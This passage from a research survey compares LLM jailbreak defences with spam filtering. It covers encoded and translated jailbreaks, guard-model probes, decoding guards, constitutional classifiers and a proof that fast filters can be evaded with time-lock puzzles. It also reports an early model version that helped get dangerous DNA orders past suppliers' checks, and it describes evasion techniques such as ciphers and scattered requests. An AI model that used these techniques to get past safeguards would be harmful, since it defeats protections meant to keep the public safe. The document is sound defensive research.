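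Wang and colleagues think the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. Llama's score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But the score does not predict which languages are unsafe, since Llama answered only 3.5 percent of the harmful requests in German, which had the lowest score of the three. Plots of the activations support the explanation better, because the harmful requests that got answers lie between the two groups.

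### Two guards and 19 encodings

*Unread or Unenforced?* used a linear probe on encoded text to test two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Neither is a chat model, so the results do not show how a chatbot handles the same requests. The test set contained 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects, each written in 19 encodings. Twelve of the encodings were codes and ciphers, and the other seven changed the look or order of the text.

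The researchers trained the probe on the guard's activations for plain text, then used it unchanged on the encoded versions. A probe trained on encoded text might have learned some accidental difference between the two sets. If the plain-text probe still worked on the encoded text, the guard had probably recovered some of the meaning. The researchers recorded the guard's verdict from the same run.

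The main difficulty was deciding when the probe had really detected meaning. The table shows how many of the 19 encodings remained after each additional check.

| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Probe does better than chance | 17 | 12 |
| Still does so after controlling for length | 6 | 7 |
| Does clearly better than on codes the base model cannot decode | 4 | 4 |
| Works on requests it was not trained on | 3 | 4 |
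| Guard blocks more than it does for harmless plain text with the same introduction | 3 | 3 |

The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Encoding preserves this difference, so a probe could do better than chance by detecting length. The original probe had also been trained on the plain version of every request, so it could recognise a particular request instead of its meaning. When the researchers tested it on new requests, its best score fell from 0.985 to 0.845, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

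The last check tested whether the guard was reacting only to the line announcing the encoding, which came with every encoded request. With one encoding, WildGuard blocked 25 of the 100 harmful requests, but it blocked 44 of the 100 harmless ones when they were in plain text with the same announcement.

Without these checks, the study would have reported that Llama Guard read 77 of the 100 harmful requests in one letter-shift cipher and blocked none. The model Llama Guard was built from could not decode that cipher at all, so the probe was almost certainly detecting something else.

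Three encodings passed every check for both guards: look-alike letters, invisible characters inserted into the text, and reversed word order, which the researchers included only as a control. The guards blocked most harmful requests in all three. The evidence that a guard read some requests without blocking them was clear only for invisible characters, at about 8 per 100 for Llama Guard and 7 per 100 for WildGuard.

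Even those figures are uncertain. The researchers counted a request as read if its probe score was higher than 75 percent of the scores for harmless requests, so a quarter of harmless requests would count too. Llama Guard failed to block 17 of the harmful requests with invisible characters, and WildGuard failed to block 29. If the probe scored these no differently from harmless requests, about 4 and 7 of them would still count as read, so WildGuard's figure could come entirely from such errors. But the researchers consider both figures lower bounds, because a probe tends to miss some requests that the guard did read if the probe was not trained on them.

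The guards blocked almost nothing in any of the twelve codes and ciphers. They may have been unable to read these encodings, since the models they were built from could decode few of them. But a linear probe cannot confirm this, because it detects only information stored in a simple form at the place it examines. The study therefore treats these encodings as unmeasured.

The low block rates show that neither guard treated a cipher as suspicious in itself. Graham's filter learned to treat misspellings as evidence of spam, but these guards let through almost all the enciphered requests, which they may have been unable to read.

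### Training refusals to carry over

Chua and colleagues tried to repair the link between recognising harm and refusing. For each harmful training request, their method measures how closely the activations line up with the harmfulness direction (*p*ₕ) and the refusal direction (*p*ᵣ), and adds a penalty of

max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ),

where *m* is a target level. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach the target. Harmless requests incur a penalty if either signal is positive. The method applies the same penalties during the reply, because a request hidden in code may produce no signal before then. Averaged over four jailbreaks, the training cut attack success by a factor of almost five in both models, without making them refuse more harmless requests.

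Another approach is to give the model safety examples in many languages. Models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, replaced the harmful words with labels, had a model translate the resulting harmless sentence, and then replaced the labels with words in the new language. They turned 200 harmful requests into a test in 60 languages, which also includes harmless versions of the same sentences. The table gives results for five open models before any extra training.

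| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo looked perfectly safe in English but not in translation, while Llama did worse in English than in translation. The translated requests also had new words in the gaps, so language may not explain the whole difference. GPT-OSS got its low rate partly by refusing nearly a third of the harmless requests, although human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless only 65 percent of the time. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can reliably refuse harmful requests in many languages without refusing everything.

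Extra training on data of this kind reduced harmful answers in the weaker models but also had drawbacks. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 15.9 to 2.0 percent, but its score on school maths problems fell from 84.0 to 68.5 percent. Olmo 3 7B's rate fell from 21.5 to 2.9 percent, but it refused 19.8 percent of the harmless versions, up from 2.7 percent.

The improvement was almost as large in languages that the training had left out, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that languages share a refusal mechanism. This gives some reason to hope that training will carry over to encodings too, as Tülu 3's did to look-alike letters. But models learn languages from a great deal of ordinary writing, so the training may help less with an unfamiliar cipher.

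Reasoning models can also decode a request before deciding whether to answer it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it replies:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it requests together with the relevant safety rules, and collect replies whose reasoning refers to those rules.
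3. Remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and apply them.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a grader that can see the rules.

Ordinary safety training leaves the model to infer the rules from examples. Here it learns the text of the rules as well.

OpenAI's main example is a ROT13-encoded request for a way to take payments that the police could not trace. The user told o1 to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request into English, compared it with the rules and refused. It also treated the encoding as a sign that the user was trying to get around the policy. Because o1 had deobfuscated the request itself, using some extra computation, its training on plain text applied directly.

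A single example chosen by the developer does not show how often this works. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting jailbreaks from StrongREJECT and answering harmless requests. It also says the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations, but the announcement gives no separate figures for encoded requests or other languages.

*On Deliberative Alignment*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, points out that people had designed these jailbreaks for models without such training, so attackers would probably develop new ones aimed at o1's reasoning. Another reason for caution is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had mixed results with ciphers when reasoning.

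*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) argues that training on direct refusals generalises poorly to unfamiliar jailbreaks, and reports large improvements from training models to reason about safety guidelines first. But *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained this way back to the base model, the version before safety training, so teaching a model to reason may not remove all the unsafe behaviour it had already learned.

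### What jailbreaks reveal about a model's values

The online post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that models never internalized the rule against helping people cause serious harm. The rule is simple and appears throughout the training data, and companies have strong reasons to teach it. Yet models have broken it when a user changed a request's language, tense or encoding. The post concludes that safety training taught models narrow cues that happened to produce refusals on the training examples. It presents this as evidence against the view that capable models will pick up human values more or less automatically.

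The obvious reply is that any defence fails repeatedly under attack. Image classifiers and spam filters did, and nobody drew conclusions about their values. A commenter on the post adds that people and cryptographic systems also have inputs that defeat them, such as the correct password. The important question is how hard such an input is to find.

According to a footnote in the post, models seem to know the rule and break it anyway. Zhao and colleagues' results support this for some jailbreaks, and Chua and colleagues' results support it for role play. There is much less support for it in the case of disguised requests. The request hidden in code produced little sign that the model recognised harm before replying, and the guard study found very few cases where a request was read but not blocked. A model that does not recognise the harm is not knowingly breaking a rule. But if it understands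 the request and still misses the harm, it may have learned the rule too narrowly, which is the post's main claim.

Other commenters argue that many jailbreaks work by deceiving the model. In a well-known example, the user asks for a napalm recipe, claiming that a late grandmother used to recite it as a lullaby. A model that believes the story may have reasonable values but poor judgment, since the answer would do little harm if the story were true. This argument does not apply to a request that is only translated or enciphered, because it contains no false story.

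The comparison with other defences under attack also works less well for simple disguises. Translating a request into Zulu often worked on GPT-4 without the attacker having to adapt to its defences. A model with a general rule against causing harm should have refused, at least when it understood the Zulu. Olmo's results in 2026 fit the same criticism, since it answered none of the original English requests and 13.7 percent of the translated ones. Qwen3.5's results do not fit it, and neither does the improvement in languages left out of the extra training, which would be surprising if models learned only separate cues for each language.

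## 2024–2026: Guards that decode, their costs and their proven limits

Developers can also deal with disguised requests by improving the model's guard, without changing the model itself. Guards resemble spam filters more closely than refusals do, so the history of spam should be most useful here. The open guards in the September 2026 study blocked almost no requests written in standard codes. Other developers have built guards that decode a request before checking it, or that learn to treat a disguise as a warning sign. Their results are relevant to two of the predictions: that a recognisable disguise soon stops working and becomes evidence of abuse, and that decoding works but takes extra computation.

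### Testing the model and the guard together

Many jailbreak studies attack a model with no safety filter, although companies often deploy one. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tried ten published attacks on seven models and ran the results through six filters. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Five of the filters checked both the prompt and the reply, and a prompt got through only if the filter flagged neither.

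Nearly every attack was caught by at least one filter. This is weak evidence that the filters work, because Meta's PromptGuard flagged every prompt in a separate test, including the harmless ones. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which, when used as a filter, let through at most 9 percent of the prompts from any attack on any model.

The attack most like an encoded jailbreak was CodeChameleon, which hides a request in a programming task that also contains the means to decrypt it. Without a filter, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 71 percent of the requests. The table shows how the filters performed against this attack on GPT-4o and on undisguised requests.

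| Filter | Disguised prompts let through | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 41% | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 13% | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 0% | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe (prompts only) | 100% | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 2% | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

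InjecGuard caught all the disguised prompts but fewer than half of the plain ones. It was trained to spot manipulated prompts, so it was presumably reacting to the disguise and not to the request. Graham's spam filter similarly treated "V1agra" as stronger evidence of spam than "Viagra". GradSafe, by contrast, caught nearly all the plain requests and none of the disguised ones.

Excluding filters that flagged everything or missed plain requests, o3 was the most accurate on disguised prompts. It was also expensive, at about one cent per request, and took about 250 times as long as Llama Guard. It flagged more than twice as many harmless requests as Llama Guard did. These were difficult cases, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has changed in recent decades, so both filters should flag a smaller share of ordinary users' harmless requests.

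The attacks in the main test were not designed to get past filters. Automated search has beaten deployed classifiers without relying on ciphers. In a small test by Xin and colleagues, it succeeded 88.3 percent of the time with OpenAI's moderation service in place and 97.6 percent of the time with no filter.

### Decoding before checking

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, added a decoding step to Llama Guard 3. Their system processes each prompt as follows:

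1. Try to decode the prompt as Base64.
2. If that fails, identify the language. If it is Zulu, translate the prompt into English with Google Translate.
3. Otherwise, try every possible letter shift and keep the version that reads most like English. A prompt already in English needs no shift.
4. Give the result to Llama Guard, which labels it safe or unsafe.

They also retrained Llama Guard on 940 jailbreaks of ten types, all labelled unsafe. To save computing power, they trained about 4 million added parameters and left the original 8 billion unchanged. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each system blocked.

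| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Letter-shift cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |
| All ten attacks | 57.48% | 94.05% |

Decoding accounts for only part of the improvement. Llama Guard blocked only 81.64 percent of the same requests in plain English, so perfect decoding would have raised the Base64 figure only to about that level. When Yang and colleagues tested the two changes separately, decoding alone raised the average share blocked across the ten attacks to 76.23 percent, and retraining alone raised it to 92.31 percent.

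Adding decoding to the retrained guard therefore gained less than 2 points. Only three of the ten attacks used an encoding the system could undo. If decoding made no difference to the other seven, the retrained guard must have blocked about four-fifths of the encoded prompts without decoding them. It had probably learned to classify anything in those formats as unsafe.

This would be a problem for people with honest reasons to use Base64 or write in Zulu. Decoding should help them, since a harmless message becomes ordinary English before the guard checks it. But the test for false positives used 2,000 ordinary English instructions, so it does not show how either version treats harmless encoded text. On the ordinary instructions, false positives were rare. Yang and colleagues report a combined score,

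√(share of harmful prompts blocked × (1 − false positive rate)),

of 96.44 percent. With 94.05 percent of harmful prompts blocked, this implies a false positive rate of about 1 percent.

Decoding added 37.7 milliseconds to a check that took 333, an increase of 11 percent. Nearly all of the added time went to letter shifts, because the system runs its language detector on each shifted version. These are median times for all prompts, most of which were not in Zulu, so they probably leave out translation time.

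A 2005 program that used a hidden Markov model to recover disguised words was too slow for spam filters, even at 240 characters a second. Chatbots have more computing available for each message, and a request can be much shorter than an email. The program could process an 86-character request in 0.36 seconds, about as long as Llama Guard takes to check it.

DecipherGuard is faster because it tries only a short list of known codes, whereas the hidden Markov model could handle substitutions it had never seen. Extending the list would not solve the problem, because a guard could try all 25 shifts of the alphabet but not the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange it. With enough text, it could work out a rearranged alphabet from letter frequencies, but an attacker can also invent other kinds of cipher. The guard thus has the same weakness as a list of misspellings, although each entry in DecipherGuard's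 list covers every message in a given code.

### Asking the model to decode

An encoded jailbreak only works if the model can read it, so a guard could ask the model to do the decoding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, built a system like this for models that accept both images and text:

1. Recover. The model transcribes any text in an image and describes the rest in one sentence.
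2. Decode. The model restates the request in one or two plain sentences, without answering it.
3. Check. An ordinary guard examines the restated request. If the guard passes it, the model answers the original.
4. Recheck, in some versions. The guard also examines the transcript or the original text, and blocks the request if it flags either version.

The researchers tested the system on 100 harmful requests in eleven disguises, using two small open models and five guards. Five of the disguises were text, including Base64 and computer code, and six were images.

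Transcribing the images led the four guards that could read only text to block 69 to 84 percentage points more of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 also blocked 9 points more of the harmless images, while Qwen3Guard blocked 70 points more. Both received the same kind of transcripts, so the increase in false positives depended mainly on the guard.

Transcribing the request worked better than restating it. WildGuard blocked 92 percent of harmful images when given the raw transcript, but only 69 percent when given the restated request. The transcripts kept about 80 percent of the request's main words, compared with about 40 percent for the restated versions. A model that summarises a request may lose the detail that makes it harmful. Lee and Ng's program for spam also lost information when it guessed the wrong word.

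An attacker can try several disguises, so Zhang and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of the eleven worked. With the best guard alone, a single disguise worked on average 17 to 20 percent of the time, but at least one disguise worked for 66 percent of requests on one model and 82 percent on the other. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two of the guards. Without any guard, attackers succeeded on 89 percent of the harmful requests, and the model refused 25.8 percent of the harmless ones.

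| | Guard alone | With decoding | With decoding and recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard: harmful requests answered | 77% | 68% | 43% |
| WildGuard: harmless requests refused | 48.2% | 62.3% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 3: harmful requests answered | 66% | 78% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3: harmless requests refused | 29.0% | 33.2% | 35.5% |

Decoding made Llama Guard 3 less effective because the guard had been reacting to the disguise. It blocked 94 percent of the harmful requests written as computer code, but only 21 percent once the model had restated them in plain language. It also blocked 61 percent of harmless requests written as code, compared with 10 percent of those in plain text. As the history of spam filtering predicts, this guard treats one kind of disguise as evidence of abuse, but it would also block many harmless requests from programmers who use chatbots.

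The researchers tried 30 combinations of model, guard and method. None kept attackers' success rate at or below 40 percent while refusing fewer than 70 percent of the harmless requests. Adding a defence that paraphrases a request several times and takes a vote reduced attackers' success rate to 30 percent, but the system still refused 84 percent of the harmless requests. They tested this addition on only one model and guard.

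These refusal rates would be unacceptable in a real product, but the test was hard. The harmless requests came from a benchmark of questions that look harmful, and one of the two models refused 59.8 percent of them with no guard. The models doing the decoding were small, and the guards checked only inputs. A stronger model might preserve more of a request when restating it, and checking outputs could catch some harmful answers.

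The system needed 2.2 times as many calls to the model as a guard alone and took 1.9 times as long. This supports the prediction that decoding requires more computation, but the spam record gave less indication of how many false positives it would cause. A chatbot company may tolerate twice the computing, but not a guard that blocks most harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

### Classifiers trained on many disguises

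Anthropic trained its guards to recognise disguised requests directly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company began with a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. In the version for chemical weapons, for example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is not. The training then had four stages:

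1. A language model without refusal training writes requests and replies for every category on the list.
2. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and apply known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. The meaning stays the same, so each new version keeps its label.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
4. Anthropic trains two classifiers, which are themselves language models, on the results and a large stock of harmless text. One checks the user's input. The other scores the reply as the model writes it and stops the reply if the score goes too high.

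Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code for the conversation, or to disguise the reply so that nobody could understand it without seeing the request. This is the clearest case of a developer treating disguise as evidence of abuse. The rule should affect fewer honest users than a ban on unusual text, because someone who only pastes in Base64 is not asking for a secret code.

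An early version was very hard to break but too strict to use. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions on a forbidden subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of the methods in their 113 reports got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But this version would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

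Participants tried encodings, but in the most successful reports they mainly used other methods. Some reworded questions to sound harmless, and others got very long answers that the automatic grader scored highly because they mentioned so much. Spammers had also stopped disguising some of their messages once filters could recognise the tricks.

Anthropic then trained a less strict version for chemical weapons, the one that cut attackers' success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent in a test that included disguises left out of its training. This version increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74 percent, so broader coverage seems to produce more false positives.

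These results are partial evidence against the prediction that guards must decode text to catch new disguises, because the classifiers caught attacks unlike their training examples without a separate decoding step. However, the classifiers are language models and may be able to read many codes themselves. The published average also mixes ciphers with other attacks, so it does not show how well the classifiers handled an unfamiliar cipher.

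### A cheaper successor

Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty participant had found one universal jailbreak, presumably in another round of testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, or have the model reply in innocent-sounding substitute words that the output classifier could not interpret without seeing the request. Two such attacks lowered the model's score on a science test from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. The researchers expected attackers to find versions that did less damage to the model's answers.

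The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks each part of the reply together with the request. An attacker who scatters a request must eventually get the model to reassemble it, and the result often looks like the ciphers the classifier already detects. Running a larger classifier on everything took 50 percent more compute than the old system, so the researchers then looked for ways to reduce it.

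Their final design first checks every exchange with a linear probe on the activations of the model it protects. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one 27-billion-parameter model, a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In live traffic the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a full classifier. For those, the system combined the two scores as

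0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Fumera and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for image spam in 2006, using OCR only on messages that faster checks could not classify. Anthropic's probe has an additional advantage because it can use any information about the request's meaning that the model has already computed, while an outside guard has to compute it separately.

The table compares four systems. A weakness counts as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

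| System | Added computation, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The newest system would add less than 1 percent to the cost of running the model, assuming the system in the first row still added about 23.7 percent, so computation is no longer much of an obstacle. The newest system blocked at most one harmless query in 2,000, but it covers only a few kinds of weapon. A guard against fraud, hacking and self-harm would have to classify many more ordinary conversations.

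The four security rates are less precise than their decimal places imply, because they come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, out of between 198,000 and 695,000 attempts each. One more discovery would have doubled the newest system's rate to 0.010, slightly above the rates of the two systems before it. Nobody in the paid testing found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in about 1,736 hours. Expert testers outside that programme did find some universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

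### Retraining from a single example

Spam filters kept up with new misspellings because users reported the messages that got through. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a guard could learn from new jailbreaks in the same way. A developer who discovers a successful jailbreak has another language model generate up to 1,000 similar ones for different harmful requests. The developer then retrains the guard on all of them, together with harmless queries, and adjusts its threshold to keep false positives about the same.

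The researchers tested this on six types of attack, with Llama Guard 2 protecting three different models. After the guard had seen one example of each type, the success rate of those attacks fell more than 240-fold. For variants the guard had not seen, it fell more than 15-fold. Without the extra written examples, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the guard had all of them.

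One of the six types used ciphers. The guard trained on letter-shift ciphers or letters written as code numbers, and the unseen variant was Morse code. The published averages cover all six types, so they don't show how well training on one code carried over to another.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write search patterns to match the known attacks, much as people once wrote rules for SpamAssassin. With a single example, the patterns cut the success rate of those attacks more than 15-fold, but they did much worse against unseen variants than retraining the guard did. This fits the prediction that lists of variants fail. Retraining worked better because the guard could learn what the examples had in common.

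Graham's filter could use a new misspelling as evidence only after it had appeared several times. Here one jailbreak was enough, because a language model could generate the repeated examples that spammers used to supply themselves. But somebody still has to find the first one. Peng and colleagues assumed that a company could identify successful attacks by examining replies afterwards, and suggested monitoring and rewards for people who report problems. They also warned that retraining may come too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

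Theory also supports continual retraining. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adaptive attack. NIST therefore recommends that organisations keep monitoring and updating their defences. Microsoft's researchers had reached the same conclusion about spam filters from experience.

### What a much faster filter cannot do

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proved a different limit, which applies even to a guard with perfect training data. If a guard has much less computing time than the model it protects, there can be harmful prompts that the guard cannot tell from harmless ones.

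The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can open after a set number of computing steps, but nobody can open much sooner, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have not proved that such puzzles exist, but they have plausible designs. The best known, from 1996, uses a number *n* that is the product of two large primes, *p* and *q*. The key to the message is

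*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where *r* is a random number and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Anyone can find *s* by starting with *r* and squaring it *t* times, taking the remainder each time. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers do not help much. The person who made the puzzle knows *p* and *q* and can take a shortcut, by calculating *e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and then *s* = *r*^*e* mod *n*.

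If *p* is 5, *q* is 11, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, squaring *r* ten times modulo 55 gives 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The shortcut starts with 2¹⁰, which is 1,024 and leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 40. Then 2²⁴ mod 55 is also 16. Real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out *p* and *q* from *n*.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Lock a harmful request in a puzzle, and convert the puzzle into a form that looks like random numbers to anyone without time to solve it.
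2. Any program that writes varied, innocent prompts makes random choices. Use the converted puzzle to make those choices. The result is an ordinary-looking prompt.
3. A model with enough time can work back from the prompt to the puzzle, solve it and read the request.
4. Suppose a much faster filter could tell this prompt from an innocent one. It could then also tell the puzzle from random numbers without solving it, which contradicts the assumption.

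The filter therefore has to treat the two kinds of prompt alike, either blocking innocent users or letting the harmful request reach the model. Better training does not help, because the filter does not have enough time to tell the prompts apart.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters that check replies, even filters with more computing time than the model. It applies when harm is hard to recognise, for example because it depends on what happens after somebody carries out a business plan. They construct a case in which no efficient filter can tell a harmful reply from a safe one, although the two have different effects. The limit does not apply if a filter can easily tell from the text whether a reply is harmful, so plainly written weapon instructions may be easier to catch in a reply than a disguised request is to catch in a prompt.

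The mail servers that lacked the computing power to display HTML, and so let split words through, had a similar problem. But displaying an email takes a limited amount of work, so faster computers could eventually close the gap. The maker of a time-lock puzzle chooses how much work it requires, and can always make it take too long for the filter to solve as long as the model has more time. Computer scientists had earlier proposed similar puzzles as a defence against spam, to make senders use computing time on every message.

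Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any guard with fewer computing resources than its model. The theorem about prompts shows only that, for any source of innocent prompts, some model exists that a fast filter cannot protect. The model in the proof has a special procedure for finding and solving puzzles, and the theorem does not imply that today's chatbots have one. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside regulator who cannot inspect a model would need a filter that works for all models.

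Their experiments used ordinary ciphers instead of time-lock puzzles. Llama Guard 2 let through 34 percent of 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plain text and 66 to 88 percent in five simple encodings. This shows that a small guard can be worse at decoding text than the model it protects, though a better-trained guard of the same size might handle these codes well. According to Quanta Magazine, another team used a simple cipher in 2025 to get forbidden information from several commercial chatbots. That result counts against the prediction that recognisable codes soon stop working, at least for companies that had not trained their guards on such codes.

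The theorem does not cover a guard that can use the model's internal activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that safe filtering needs this access, along with about as much computing as the model itself uses. Anthropic's newest system has this access, and its probe reuses computation the model has already done. The theorem does not show that such a guard will work, and a probe can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form. But this kind of guard does not have to decode a request separately once the model has decoded it in order to answer.

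## 2025–2026: From judging messages to judging accounts

Even a guard that can read everything its model can read will miss some misuse if it checks one conversation at a time. An attacker can divide a project among many conversations, none of them harmful by itself, or keep trying after each refusal. Mail services dealt with persistent spammers by keeping a record of each sender. The fifth prediction is that AI companies will keep similar records of each account, and by late 2026 the companies with the most capable models had partly done so.

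### Reviewing the whole account

A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model, released in September, that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expects attackers to combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. Its checks for misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity have three stages:

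1. Fast classifiers scan every conversation for these subjects. They pass anything relevant to a slower reasoning model, which blocks high-risk replies.
2. If an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI examines it more closely, using software and sometimes people. Repeated attempts to link several exploits together, for example, count against a user.
3. OpenAI then chooses a response. It can monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for trusted access, withdraw advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

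OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more cautious boundary for refusals, which the company turns on for accounts it considers risky. Astra can therefore answer a question from one account and refuse the same question from another. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the monitoring systems also consider more context for accounts with the stricter boundary.

A ban achieves little if the user can open another account. In a statement reposted by The AI Brief as *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. It also looks for accounts that work together. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, covers coordinated campaigns to copy a model's abilities by collecting its output.

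Business customers are harder to deal with because one account may serve thousands of people. Email blacklists had a similar problem when honest senders shared an IP address with a spammer. OpenAI lets these customers label each request with an identifier for the person who made it, so it can act against that person without cutting off everyone else on the account.

### Different models for different users

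Companies also decide in advance who may use their models for sensitive work. OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, Daybreak, accepts applications from organisations and from individuals who verify their identity. Its biology programme is for vetted organisations, and OpenAI reviews what they intend to do.

The table shows how often GPT-6 Astra completed two kinds of security work with standard access and with Daybreak Blue, a form of trusted access.

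| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking a system to test its defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

This is good evidence for the fifth prediction, because the outcome depends far more on the user than on the request. Trusted users still face limits, though. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests in a separate test of varied cybersecurity requests.

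Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Google also limits its strongest cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

Attackers want trusted accounts for the same reason that fraudsters want a supplier's hacked email account. OpenAI lists stolen accounts as a threat and requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

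Companies that turn off guards for trusted users also depend more on the model's own refusals. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the independent evaluator SecureBio describes asking several versions of OpenAI's newest flagship model to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks. Every version with the full safeguards refused all the requests. But an early version without the biology guards refused only 2.1 percent, although earlier models had refused everything under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the guards.

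### Counterparts in email

Most of these measures have a rough counterpart in the defences against spam.

| Measure for chatbots | Nearest counterpart in email | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing an account's conversations | Sender reputation | Each AI company sees only its own users |
| Stricter refusals for risky accounts | Sending a doubtful sender's mail to the spam folder | The user can see a refusal at once |
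| Account bans | Blacklists | A ban applies at one company |
| Identity checks | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | They verify a person or organisation instead of a domain |
| Access tiers | Rules for bulk senders | They depend on identity and purpose instead of volume |
| Bug bounties | Users' spam reports | The company has to pay for the reports |

Shared blacklists are one of the most useful defences against spam. AI companies have no common blacklist of abusive users, so somebody banned by one company can try another.

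Companies have started to share information about jailbreaks, which may be a first step. OpenAI is working with others on a common rating system, and Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with its partners. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scale has five levels, based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks and how broadly. Such a scale could also help settle disputes. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. But the scale rates methods, so companies cannot use it to learn whom others have banned.

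There is also no equivalent of the payments to spammers' shops, which Levchenko and colleagues proposed cutting off. A person who misuses a chatbot pays only the AI company, if they pay at all. Fraudsters must still collect money from their victims, but someone looking for instructions to build a weapon has no customers to collect from.

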